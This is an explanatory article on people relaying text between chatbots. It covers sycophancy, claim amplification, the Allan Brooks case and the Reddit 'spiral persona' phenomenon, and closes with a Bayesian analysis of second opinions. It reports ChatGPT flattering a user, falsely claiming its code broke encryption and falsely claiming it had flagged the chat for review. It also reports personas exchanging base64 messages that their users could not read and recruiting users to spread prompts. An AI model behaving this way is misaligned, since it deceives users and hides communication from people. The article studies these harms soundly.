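# When two language models read each other's outputs through a person: agreement, drift and shared stories

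## What a relayed loop between two chatbots is

A relayed loop is an exchange in which a person copies text from one chatbot to another and carries the reply back. The chatbots are usually rival products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The products are not connected to each other, so one receives the other's text only when the person pastes it in.

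Most of this relaying is mundane. In *The Room* (2026), a Product Hunt listing for software that connects two chatbots, the maker recalls working with Claude on part of a task, copying the useful part into ChatGPT and sometimes bringing the result back. Other people want a second model's verdict on an idea. Allan Brooks, for example, took a mathematical theory he had developed with ChatGPT to Gemini in 2025. In exchanges like these, the two models sometimes endorse and expand each other's claims over several rounds, leaving the person with two enthusiastic reviews of an idea that nobody has tested.

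### One cycle, step by step

In a fictional case, Nadia, a retired surveyor, notices that five market towns in her county stand at nearly equal distances along an old road. She asks chatbot A whether a rule could explain the spacing. A replies that the observation is original and may reflect a general principle of settlement, but adds that five towns is a small sample. Nadia pastes the praise into chatbot B and writes, "Here is an assessment of my theory. Do you agree?" B agrees and suggests that the principle may hold across medieval Europe. She takes B's reply back to A and says that an independent reviewer agrees. A congratulates her on the confirmation and offers to draft a paper.

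The claim now covers a continent instead of one road, although nobody has measured a sixth town. Amplification is this growth in a claim's strength or scope as it passes from turn to turn without new evidence.

Each model worked from its context, which is all the text in front of it when it writes its next reply. Claude Platform Docs' *Context windows* compares the context to a working memory, separate from the text used in training. The context fills as the chat goes on, because every message and reply stays in it and becomes input for the next turn. In Nadia's loop the two contexts looked like this.

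| Moment | A's context | B's context |
|---|---|---|
| A writes its first reply | Nadia's question | Empty |
| B writes its reply | Nadia's question; A's whole reply, with the warning about the small sample | Nadia's introduction; the praise, without the warning |
| A writes its second reply | All of the above in A's chat; Nadia's remark about a reviewer; B's reply | Nadia's introduction; the praise; B's reply |

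The table leaves out the instructions that the companies place in each context, which Nadia may never see. It also assumes that both chats start with no earlier messages and no stored memory of the user. But chatbots can keep a memory across chats, and *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how chatbots affirm their users, points out that this memory draws on earlier conversations unless the user turns it off. If Nadia had discussed her towns with B for a month, B's context might not start empty.

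ChatGPT also drops parts of a conversation that has grown too long, favouring the newest and most relevant text, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The user may not know what was dropped. ChatGPT could therefore lose a warning from the first reply but keep later praise.

Pasted text usually arrives as part of the user's message. Each message in a chat has a role label for its source, which can be the company, the developer of an app, the user, the model itself or a tool. Whatever Nadia types or pastes gets the user label, which OpenAI describes as covering input from end users but also as a "catch-all" for data. So A's praise reaches B under the same label as Nadia's own words. If she doesn't mark where the quotation begins, B can identify it only from the style and meaning of the text.

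Richard Coyne's blog post *Pond algae* gives an example of the confusion. Coyne relayed messages about a green pond between ChatGPT and Claude by hand, then asked ChatGPT to summarise the conversation. ChatGPT wrote that it had recommended water hyacinths and parrot's feather and that "you" had appreciated the advice, but Claude had both suggested the plants and expressed the thanks.

The companies have rules for pasted material, but these mostly concern whether the model should obey instructions in it. OpenAI gives instructions in a user's unquoted text the user's authority and gives quoted text none. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to treat instructions inside a shared document as information, not as commands. These rules don't address a pasted compliment, which contains no instruction. Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgement about how far to believe such material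 and to be more sceptical of unreliable sources, which leaves a lot to the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August revision of the Model Spec that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is closer to Nadia's situation.

Neither model can open the other chat, so B can't see the warning about five towns and A can't see the question "Do you agree?" A therefore can't tell that the independent reviewer had read A's own praise before answering. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI shows users at most a summary of it, so Nadia couldn't pass on the full reasoning even if she wanted to, and B may get A's conclusion without it.

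### What the person decides

Between any two replies the person makes four choices: what to copy, what to omit, how to introduce it and when to stop.

Copying accurately and choosing what to leave out are separate decisions. Nadia's quotation was word for word, but even an exact quotation can leave out the sentence that mattered. A person can also leave out whole answers. If Nadia had consulted three chatbots and passed on only the warmest answer, nobody could have told from any single message that she had left out the other two.

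When a person pastes one chatbot's output into another, the way they introduce it can change the second chatbot's task, even if the pasted text is identical. A person who writes "Do you agree?" is asking for a yes or a no, while one who writes "A chatbot wrote this about my idea, list the ways it could be wrong" is asking for objections. Adding "an independent reviewer thinks so" gives the text a credential.

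The last message in a loop depends partly on when the person decides to stop, which is easy to overlook. The loop may end in approval because the person kept going until both models approved, or in an objection because the person stopped at the first serious one. Anyone who reads only the last message should want to know how the person decided when to stop.

Software can do some of this work. TechRadar's *Claude hit me with a usage limit* describes a browser extension that moves a whole conversation into another chatbot's prompt box and labels who wrote what, so the user doesn't have to trim the text and authorship stays clear. The user still writes the next question and decides when to stop.

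### Conversations with no person in them

Researchers often let models talk to each other directly, with no person taking part. This is called self-play when both are copies of the same model and mixed play when they are different models.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, used both. They opened each conversation with a neutral statement on one of 20 controversial topics, told one model to support it and the other to oppose it, and ran the debate for 20 turns. In a further version of self-play, neither copy was assigned a side. They fixed the topic, instructions and length beforehand, and nobody then edited a reply, vouched for it or stopped the conversation when it looked good.

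Automated arrangements are useful for comparison because if a pattern appears in self-play, a relaying person's choices can't have produced it there. The pattern may still depend on the opening statement and the instructions, which people also choose. They make those choices once, at the start, while Nadia makes new ones at every handover.

### Why a model tends to agree

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the context, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This procedure doesn't mark sentences in the context as checked or unchecked. Training may have made the model more likely to question some kinds of claims, and current chatbots can often add new information by searching the web or running a calculation. Without new information, several paragraphs about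 a general principle of settlement mostly make further paragraphs about it more likely.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and praise the person it is talking to. The usual explanation is training on human ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some of those signals come from people, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If people rate an agreeable answer slightly above a candid one, the update makes agreement more likely, even if no one intended that. OpenAI said this was probably part of the reason an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days.

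The condition for such a push has an exact form. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which the direction of the change depends on a covariance. Let *a* be 1 when a reply endorses the user's view and 0 when it doesn't, let *r* be the reward that the reply earns, and let *p* be the share of endorsing replies before this stage of training. Then

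Cov(*a*, *r*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward of endorsing replies − average reward of the others).

When this is positive, training at first raises the share of endorsing replies. Those replies only have to score higher on average, which can happen even if raters don't prefer flattery, partly because many of the users being endorsed are right.

How strongly people favour agreement is less clear than the standard account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the preferred reply in a pair was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in three collections of human judgements. The gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user's claim deserved it. It also depended heavily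 on the raters. On false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in one collection and 2.3 points against it in another.

Besides ratings, information about the user can add to the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. They count agreement as a fault only where the claim called for correction or resistance, which is sensible, because B did nothing wrong by agreeing if Nadia's towns really do follow a rule.

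In a relayed loop, Nadia's message to B contains A's opinion, so B's tendency to agree with the user makes it more likely to endorse A as well.

### What an attractor is

An attractor is a style, topic or state that conversations settle into from many different starting points. Ko and Geiping take the word from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where the standard illustration is a marble that ends up near the bottom of a bowl wherever on the side it is dropped. Showing that conversations have an attractor requires many that start differently and end similarly. Coyne found that his exchange in *Pond algae* became polite and repetitive, which looks like an attractor, but a single transcript can't establish one.

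An attractor needn't be grandiose. If two models keep thanking each other for gardening advice until someone stops them, they have reached an attractor without amplifying any claim. Amplification can also happen without an attractor, if each conversation inflates its own idea and no two conversations end up alike.

### The two disputes

One dispute is over how much evidence B's agreement gave Nadia. On one view, B is a useful check because a different company built it, with its own choices of data and training, so it should catch at least the mistakes peculiar to A. Its agreement is then some evidence for the idea, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely B is to agree with a true idea than with a false one. The opposing view is that Nadia has counted one source twice. The two models learned from much of the same text and may share the same blind spots, and B had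 also read A's verdict before giving its own. Asking B in a fresh conversation, without A's words, would remove the influence of A's verdict but not the effects of shared training.

The other dispute is about what drives the drift toward grandiose stories. Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, about chatbot personas whose writings users spread online, attributes the drift mainly to the models. Lopez argues that people with very different interests end up posting about the same mystical themes, but grants that users often want to bring such a persona out. A commenter on the essay objected that it left out the human side. People pass these texts on because of what they believe about them, the commenter argued, so an explanation has to cover those beliefs and the choices that follow. Someone who thinks the person is the main cause would explain Nadia's loop by her decisions to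 leave out a caveat and treat a chatbot as an independent reviewer.

Nearly everyone thinks that both the person and the chatbots contribute something, but their contributions are hard to separate. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes conversations between personas in which each message begins and ends with an elaborate formula, and Lopez suspects that the formulas are partly meant to show the user which part to copy. If so, the model's text has already influenced what the person copies, which is one of their four choices. People disagree about what would happen if one party changed and the other stayed the same: whether Nadia would have reached medieval Europe with a different pair of chatbots, and whether a more sceptical surveyor would have reached it with these two.

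## Recorded cases of people passing text between chatbots

The evidence on what happens when people pass text between chatbots comes mostly from news reports, forum posts and a few deliberate trials. The fullest account concerns Allan Brooks, who gave the New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed it for the newspaper in August 2025, and DT Next republished their article as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

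### Allan Brooks asks a second chatbot

Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, used ChatGPT for recipes, advice about his dog and similar things. On 6 May 2025, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation moved on to physics, and Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought ChatGPT's answers changed at that point from plain and accurate to flattering.

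ChatGPT soon described one of Brooks's vague ideas about time and mathematics as revolutionary. Brooks hadn't finished high school and was sceptical. At midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

Over 21 days he spent about 300 hours in the conversation. He wrote about 90,000 words and received more than a million. He named the chatbot Lawrence, and Lawrence named the theory Chronoarithmics. Its central idea was that numbers can "emerge" over time rather than being fixed.

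Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs that were supposed to break standard encryption. They made little headway, but ChatGPT reported success. Because broken encryption would put the world's payments and communications at risk, it told Brooks to warn people. He emailed messages that ChatGPT had drafted to security professionals and government agencies, and phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT explained everyone else's silence as a sign of how serious the findings were, then told Brooks that at least one security agency was probably watching him. At each step, ChatGPT treated its earlier claims as established, although no program had ever worked. The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed the formulas and programs for the reporters and found nothing persuasive in them.

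Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, in a summary of the case for a psychiatry podcast, quote one request that begins, "You're not just hyping me up, right". But all these requests went to the same chatbot, with its earlier praise in the context. Opening a new chat might not have helped either, because ChatGPT had recently gained memory of past conversations.

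The silence from experts eventually led Brooks to ask ChatGPT, which he called Lawrence, whether the whole thing could have been a hallucination. ChatGPT replied that the work was sound. Brooks then described the work and what it could do to Gemini, which he used for his job. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and added that the scenario showed how well a language model can produce convincing but false narratives. Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which conceded after a long argument that the work was not sound.

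This is a loose relay because, according to the reporters, Brooks described the work to Gemini instead of pasting in the chat. Gemini therefore probably received the claims without most of the praise that had built up in the chat.

After its confession, ChatGPT replaced its first false story with another. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports the findings of Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the chats in full. Once Brooks had realised what was happening, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no ability to do. The new story suited Brooks, who now wanted someone held to account. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claim convincing enough to ask the company whether it was true.

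People who have examined the case disagree about how much the product is to blame. Brooks sued OpenAI, and *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) lists his suit among several against the company. In the amended complaint (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), his lawyers call the harm the "predictable result" of deliberate design choices. *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design* (Canadian Lawyer) reports that they allege ChatGPT mimicked his way of speaking and used stored memories to keep prompting him.

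Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the reporters, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble, and his therapist didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan's reading gives Brooks's own state a larger role, but she still held the chatbot partly responsible, calling it an accelerant that turned a little spark into a full fire.

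### Putting the same chat in front of other models

Hill and Freedman also tested whether rival chatbots would have encouraged Brooks in the same way. They gave excerpts of his conversation with ChatGPT to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through the companies' developer interfaces, which let them recreate several turns of dialogue. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages and ended with one from Brooks, which the model then answered. In one of these final messages, Brooks wrote that he had never doubted the chatbot, was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day. Claude and Gemini both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat, much as ChatGPT had. The reporters got similar results wherever in the conversation they started.

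Gemini therefore rejected the theory when Brooks described it and endorsed it when the reporters supplied part of the chat.

| | Brooks's own consultation | The reporters' test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini, version not named | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Access | The chatbot he used for work | Developer interface |
| Context | His description of the work | Fewer than 20 messages from the chat |
| Brooks's attitude | Doubtful, wanting a verdict | In the published example, trusting and obsessed |
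| Reply | Chance of truth "approaching 0%" | Confirmed the breakthroughs |

The reporters' explanation is that Gemini received Brooks's whole scenario in one message, whereas ChatGPT had helped to build it piece by piece. That's plausible, because a recruiter's claim that he has broken the world's encryption and can build a levitation machine sounds absurd in a single paragraph, but in a long chat each message adds only a little to the one before.

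The table shows several other differences, and any of them might have contributed. The change in Brooks's attitude seems especially important. He went to Gemini because he suspected a hallucination, whereas his message about not having eaten all day didn't ask for an assessment of his mathematics. Separating the two explanations would take two more trials, one that ends the excerpt with Brooks's sceptical question and one that follows his short description with an excited message. The reporters describe neither trial. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London later ran a more controlled test with an invented user, which 404 Media covered in *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

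The newspaper's test was limited in other ways too. Hill and Freedman chose the excerpts and judged the similarity themselves, and they don't report how often they repeated each prompt, which matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Fewer than 20 messages is also a tiny part of a conversation of more than 5,000 exchanges. A more serious limit, for the dispute about what drives the drift, is that every excerpt already contained ChatGPT's replies. The test shows Claude and Gemini continuing a story that another model had helped to inflate, but it doesn't show whether either would have inflated it from a question about pi.

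It also wasn't quite a test of relaying. A rebuilt dialogue normally presents the earlier chatbot's replies as the new model's own, so Claude was probably continuing praise that looked like its own. In a relay, the praise is in the user's message, so the second model can treat it as someone else's opinion.

Even so, models from three companies endorsed a theory that hadn't persuaded Tao. Anyone who treats such agreement as confirmation has to explain why the models agreed so easily here. Gemini's rejection of Brooks's theory suggests that a second chatbot can be a useful check, since it helped him when 50 questions to ChatGPT had not. The evidence would be stronger if someone had also described a true but surprising discovery to Gemini in the same way, because a chatbot that answers "approaching 0%" to every amateur with a revolutionary theory would also have been right about Brooks.

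### Personas that talk through their users

While Brooks took one question to a second chatbot, Reddit users passed along whole conversations in the spring and summer of 2025. Adele Lopez surveyed these users that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, after reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts by hand. Lopez calls the chatbot characters in these accounts "spiral personas" because they claim to be self-aware and keep bringing up spirals and recursion.

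In a typical case, a user reported in April that ChatGPT had "awakened" and in May began posting on the persona's behalf, often a short introduction followed by a long manifesto. Posts about the user's earlier interests became rarer. Many users then took on a project, such as founding a forum or campaigning for AI rights. By July, some accounts posted almost nothing written by a person, and pairs of personas held long conversations in the comments.

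These conversations needed two people, one to paste a persona's message into a thread and another to feed it to their own chatbot and post the reply. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's March 2026 update, quotes a user who joked that "we are being used as copy and paste bots".

The personas mostly affirmed each other's self-awareness, which they called the Flame, and often called the user Flamebearer. They called the loss of memory between chats the Ache. Lopez thinks the spiral talk is the same phenomenon as the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic observed when copies of Claude talked to each other.

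One of the call-signs that opened these messages was "Let the Third Seal Hold", set between alchemical symbols. Lopez's idea that the call-signs and sign-offs also show the user where the text to copy starts and ends makes practical sense, because chatbots often surround a requested text with remarks to the user. But similar sign-offs also close posts that a user and a persona addressed to human readers, so the sign-offs and call-signs could be a habit of style that happened to make copying easier.

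One pair of personas switched to base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and Lopez presumes that the two users no longer knew what they were passing on. Lopez decoded the exchange and found that the personas had written a code of non-violence, a posting schedule and a first task for new recruits, which was to paste a set text into several AI systems and report back. The encoded messages don't show whether anyone did the task.

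Lopez also tested how much the messages written in symbols could convey, giving one to several models and telling them only that it was meant for an AI. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 gave overlapping readings about free thought and connection. Kimi K2 gave a reading closer to advice on keeping good notes, and Claude Sonnet 4 denied that there was any message. Lopez concluded that the symbols conveyed some meaning, but poorly. The overlap may not show even that, since models trained on similar text tend to make similar guesses about symbols such as a broken chain or a mirror.

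Users also moved personas between models. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a spiral persona in anybody's chatbot, and a "spore" is a longer record that defines one persona so that its user can restore it elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked. According to CivAI, users successfully moved personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, often at the chatbot's suggestion. The great majority of cases started with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of that period, and Lopez suspects that it was nearly alone in producing these personas unprompted. If so, GPT-4o could start the story itself, while other models mostly continued one that a user brought to them.

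The timing also suggests that GPT-4o played a role. Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the full pattern before January 2025 and a sharp rise around the start of April, shortly after the model was updated on 27 March. It is much less likely that people suddenly became more credulous. The later decline is harder to explain. About half of the accounts that Lopez tracked had stopped posting such material by March 2026, which Lopez links to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. But the company restored the model within days, and users may have stopped for other reasons, including boredom and bans from other forums.

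A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the pattern of text is what spreads and the persona is a symptom of it. On this view, a persona's good intentions don't guarantee safety, because a friendly persona can belong to a pattern that spreads by exhausting its users. The essay predicts that different versions will specialise in different ways of spreading, such as long private relationships or mass posting, and accepts that if the versions are still uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Checking this would require a systematic count rather than a reading of selected accounts.

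### What the posts can't settle

By September 2025 Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The range is wide because the survey had no sampling frame, a list of everyone who might have been included. Lopez searched communities devoted to awakened AIs, so people who relayed a conversation in private, or tried it once and lost interest, were unlikely to appear. The survey establishes that the pattern occurred, but it doesn't show what share of relays ended that way. The 2026 update reports that about 30% of cases led to a project, and that figure has the same limitation.

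The selection also weakens Lopez's argument from the shared themes, because anyone who identifies cases by their shared vocabulary will find that vocabulary in all of them. Lopez answers that some users were upset to see others post "their" insights, which suggests that they had arrived at them independently. But their reaction suggests only that they believed this, and they could have absorbed the themes from a Reddit thread months earlier or from a seed written by someone else.

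Another objection is that people may post such text without believing it. They may be curious, enjoy the role-play or find the result strange enough to share. In Lopez's examples, some users no longer wrote or signed the posts, or passed on base64 without decoding it, so they could hardly have endorsed every sentence. Others added disclaimers about how little they knew of the subject.

The commenter who complained that Lopez had left out the human side thought it quite likely that many of these users held false beliefs, but objected that Lopez called them deluded without describing the delusions. Someone who sincerely thinks a suffering mind needs help might post odd messages out of kindness. The commenter saw this as misguided altruism, which doesn't fit the image of a parasite and its host well. Lopez replied that most users seemed to take the ideas at least somewhat seriously and that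 the persona had planted and reinforced an inflated sense of importance in them, but declined to psychoanalyse strangers in public. Another commenter asked how Lopez knew the persona had planted this sense of importance, since people who already felt overlooked might be drawn to a chatbot that called them special. Reddit posts can't show which came first, because they usually begin after the awakening. Lopez agreed that interviews would help.

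### Relays that ended in politeness

Some people have passed text between chatbots out of curiosity, often with dull results. In January 2023, goodside (2023) posted on Twitter that copying messages between two Claudes was "boring". Adding a third Claude to intervene didn't help, although it told the other two to touch grass. Someone who had tried the same thing with several models replied that it was never as interesting as they had hoped, and wondered how much people steer language models toward interesting material without noticing.

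Richard Coyne's 2024 trial in *Pond algae* followed a similar course. Coyne asked ChatGPT and Claude to play experienced gardeners and limited replies to 50 words. Claude's first reply told ChatGPT that it was "right on track" and repeated most of its advice. The fourth of the nine messages recommended two plants, and almost nothing after it was new. The last three contained only thanks and good wishes. Coyne noticed that the two never disagreed or asked about each other's experience, which he would expect of human gardeners. The chatbots also never raised questions he had, such as how bog filters work.

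No claim grew, which counts against the idea that relaying alone produces grandiosity. Something else has to be present, perhaps a grand idea to begin with or a person who keeps asking for more. The comparison with Brooks and the Reddit users is rough, however, because their models were a year or two older, Coyne's topic had a practical answer, and 50 words leave little room for a grand theory. Coyne also had less of a personal stake in the pond problem than Brooks had in his theory, so the chatbots had only each other to flatter.

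### When the second chatbot agreed

The most important cases for the first dispute are those in which a second chatbot reads and endorses the first one's claims, and the person then acts on that endorsement. Few such cases have been published.

The closest account is a comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. The commenter had heard about people bringing out personas and wanted to study them. They fed chat transcripts from model to model, then asked the AI to condense itself into a short "personality sigil", which they pasted into new chats at the start. The persona reappeared in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, although models that reason before answering tended to drop it. Around the same time, the commenter entered a state of great energy and grandiose belief that lasted from April to late June. They published several blog posts about a physics theory they now consider basically impossible,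 and recorded an angry podcast.

This writer relayed text between several models and acted on the resulting ideas. But the account is a recollection with no transcript, so nobody can check whether the second model endorsed a particular claim or merely kept up the persona's style. The writer was also short of sleep. Another commenter thought the symptoms were those of an ordinary manic episode, and the writer conceded that they fitted closely. The relaying could have helped bring on the episode or been a result of it.

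CivAI quotes a Reddit user who believed for six months that their AI might be conscious. Like Brooks, this user stopped believing with the help of another chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly challenged ChatGPT's claims, and when the user confronted ChatGPT, it replied that it had been trying to please them. The user then asked every other AI they had been talking to, and all of them essentially agreed that it had been a performance. If the account is accurate, several chatbots had supported the story and then dropped it once the user's question changed. Lopez suspects that the confessions were as sycophantic as the original claims. If so, the chatbots' later agreement was no better as evidence than their earlier agreement.

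Kendra Hilty used both ChatGPT and Claude, but the two reports cited here don't describe her showing either chatbot what the other had written. In August 2025 she posted a series of TikTok videos about falling in love with her psychiatrist. The Medium's *How AI chatbots can amplify delusions* reports that both chatbots validated her reading of events, and Daily Dot reports that Claude called her an "oracle of truth" in one video. Both chatbots may simply have been responding to the same account from her.

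Other people took their doubts back to the chatbot they had been using. Chad Nicholls of Ohio recalls in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* that he spent six months on a therapy chatbot that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build. Whenever a test failed, he asked ChatGPT whether the project was real, and it said yes. He recognised his situation only when he saw a television report about Brooks.

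Etienne Brisson, who founded the support organisation that Nicholls and Brooks belong to, has heard from more than 400 people with similar stories. Their chats may include cases of passing text between chatbots that no journalist has described, and researchers have begun to study logs from a few such users. But support groups mostly hear from people who have stopped believing what a chatbot told them, or from their families, because someone who still believes two chatbots that agreed with each other has little reason to get in touch.

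## Is a second model's agreement evidence? The arguments on each side

Nadia, the retired surveyor with a theory about five market towns, now has endorsements from two chatbots. How much the second should change her confidence in the theory depends on a few numbers about how chatbots behave. People who trust the second endorsement and people who dismiss it mostly accept the same mathematics but disagree about those numbers.

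### The case for counting it

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the claim's odds, not its percentage chance, by that ratio. A claim with a 1% chance of being right has odds of 1 to 99.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot endorses 90% of the right theories people bring to it and 30% of the wrong ones. Its endorsement then triples the odds that a theory is right. If those odds start at 1 to 99, one endorsement raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9%. If a second chatbot with the same endorsement rates independently agrees, the odds triple again to 9 to 99, or about 8.3%. Five independent endorsements raise them to 243 to 99, or about 71%.

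After one endorsement, Nadia's theory is still probably wrong, because wrong theories vastly outnumber right ones. Out of 10,000 theories with the same starting chance as hers, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The chatbot endorses 90 of the right ones and 2,970 of the wrong ones, so only 90 of the 3,060 theories it endorses are right. But because the ratios multiply, a handful of mediocre judges can make an unlikely theory probable if they are independent and all endorse it.

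A majority vote can be similarly strong evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member votes independently with the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. With members who are right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If members are right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority less reliable, so a single member is better than a larger group.

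The imaginary chatbot qualifies for this jury, since it judges 90% of right theories and 70% of wrong ones correctly. Still, a reliable majority can approve a theory that is probably wrong. A majority of five such chatbots would approve 99% of right theories and about 16% of wrong ones. If Nadia learned only that at least three of the five had approved her theory, the probability that it is right would rise from 1% to just under 6%.

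People who pay for several chatbots make a looser version of this argument. The blog post *The Correlated Risk of Frontier AI Model Subscriptions* describes an immunologist, Derya Unutmaz, who subscribes to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude and calls them a "Grand Council of AI Advisors". When the blogger called this dangerous on Twitter, engineers objected that averaging several imperfect predictors cancels out their noise. They added that each company trains its models differently and hires different people to rate the answers.

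The blogger replied that averaging removes random errors but leaves the errors that all the models share. A random forest, the engineers' own example, averages many simple predictors called decision trees, and it works partly because the software hides some of the data from each tree. Users can't withhold parts of the internet from ChatGPT's or Claude's training data in the same way. That's a good reply, but the blogger then recommends choosing one model and cancelling the other subscriptions, which doesn't follow. Shared errors make a second opinion less valuable, but they make it worthless only if the models share all their errors. Researchers have measured how much the errors overlap.

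### What the second endorsement adds to the first

Multiplying 3 by 3 assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether the theory is right, learning A's verdict doesn't change the probability of B's. A and B can meet this condition and still agree often, because competent judges both tend to be right. *Belief Dependence*, by Barnett, gives the example of two students who each answer correctly five times out of six, so they must give the same answer at least two thirds of the time. Frequent agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini therefore doesn't show that either is repeating the other. A better test is whether, among wrong theories, A's endorsement makes B's more likely.

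Without the assumption, Nadia has to multiply by a different ratio. Write H for "the theory is right", E1 for A's endorsement and E2 for B's. The second endorsement is then worth

P(E2 | E1, H) / P(E2 | E1, not-H).

The likelihood ratio is the chance that B endorses a right theory that A has already endorsed, divided by the same chance for a wrong theory. If B merely copies A, both chances are 1 and the odds don't change. If B reads A's praise, thinks about it a little, and then endorses 95% of right theories and 80% of wrong ones, its endorsement has a ratio of about 1.19. If B declines to endorse the theory, the ratio is 5% to 20%, or 0.25.

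| What Nadia learns, starting from 1% | Multiplier for B's verdict | Chance that the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| A endorses | None yet | 2.9% |
| A endorses, B copies A | 1 | 2.9% |
| A endorses, B reads A and endorses | 1.19 | 3.5% |
| A endorses, B endorses independently | 3 | 8.3% |
| A endorses, B reads A and declines | 0.25 | 0.75% |

B's refusal leaves Nadia's estimate below the 1% she started from, despite A's favorable answer. It would take about eight further endorsements at a ratio of 1.19 to undo that refusal. B was about 80% likely to agree whatever the merits, so its agreement is only weak evidence. Before B answers, the average of Nadia's possible final estimates, weighted by their likelihood, is still 2.9%, so a very probable small rise has to offset an improbable larger fall. This is why a model that is inclined to agree can provide stronger evidence when it disagrees.

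That holds only if chatbots reject wrong theories more often than right ones. A chatbot that rejected a fifth of all theories at random would give Nadia no evidence by rejecting hers. Neither would one that rejects every amateur's theory, which was the doubt about Gemini's verdict on Allan Brooks's theory. If she asks B for a list of faults, she will get one whether her theory is good or bad, so getting one should hardly change her mind. A specific fault that she can check on a map should count for more.

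Showing B the praise makes both its refusal and its approval weaker evidence for Nadia. If B had never seen the praise, it would decline 10% of right theories and 70% of wrong ones, so its refusal would divide the odds by 7 instead of 4. With these figures, though, the approval loses far more of its value, multiplying the odds by 1.19 instead of 3.

### Newspapers and gurus

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who tries to confirm a memory by consulting a timetable that also exists only in memory. He compares this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm what it printed. According to *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*, the point is that justification has to appeal to something independent. The second copy carries the same headline whether the story is true or false, so its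 likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence.

Brooks came close to the newspaper example when he asked ChatGPT for reassurance more than 50 times in one conversation. Pasting model A's praise into model B isn't quite the same, because B could have objected. Anyone who uses the newspaper comparison to dismiss B's agreement still has to show that B is nearly a copy of A.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether the number on each side should matter. He gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, since their beliefs are identical, but their agreement gives an outsider no more reason to believe something than the guru's word alone. An extra opinion can therefore be reliable without adding evidence.

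Goldman's proof uses the same ratio as Nadia's calculation, and it applies to more than slavish followers. Suppose a follower adopts the guru's opinion only 40% of the time. If that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong, it cancels out of the ratio, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

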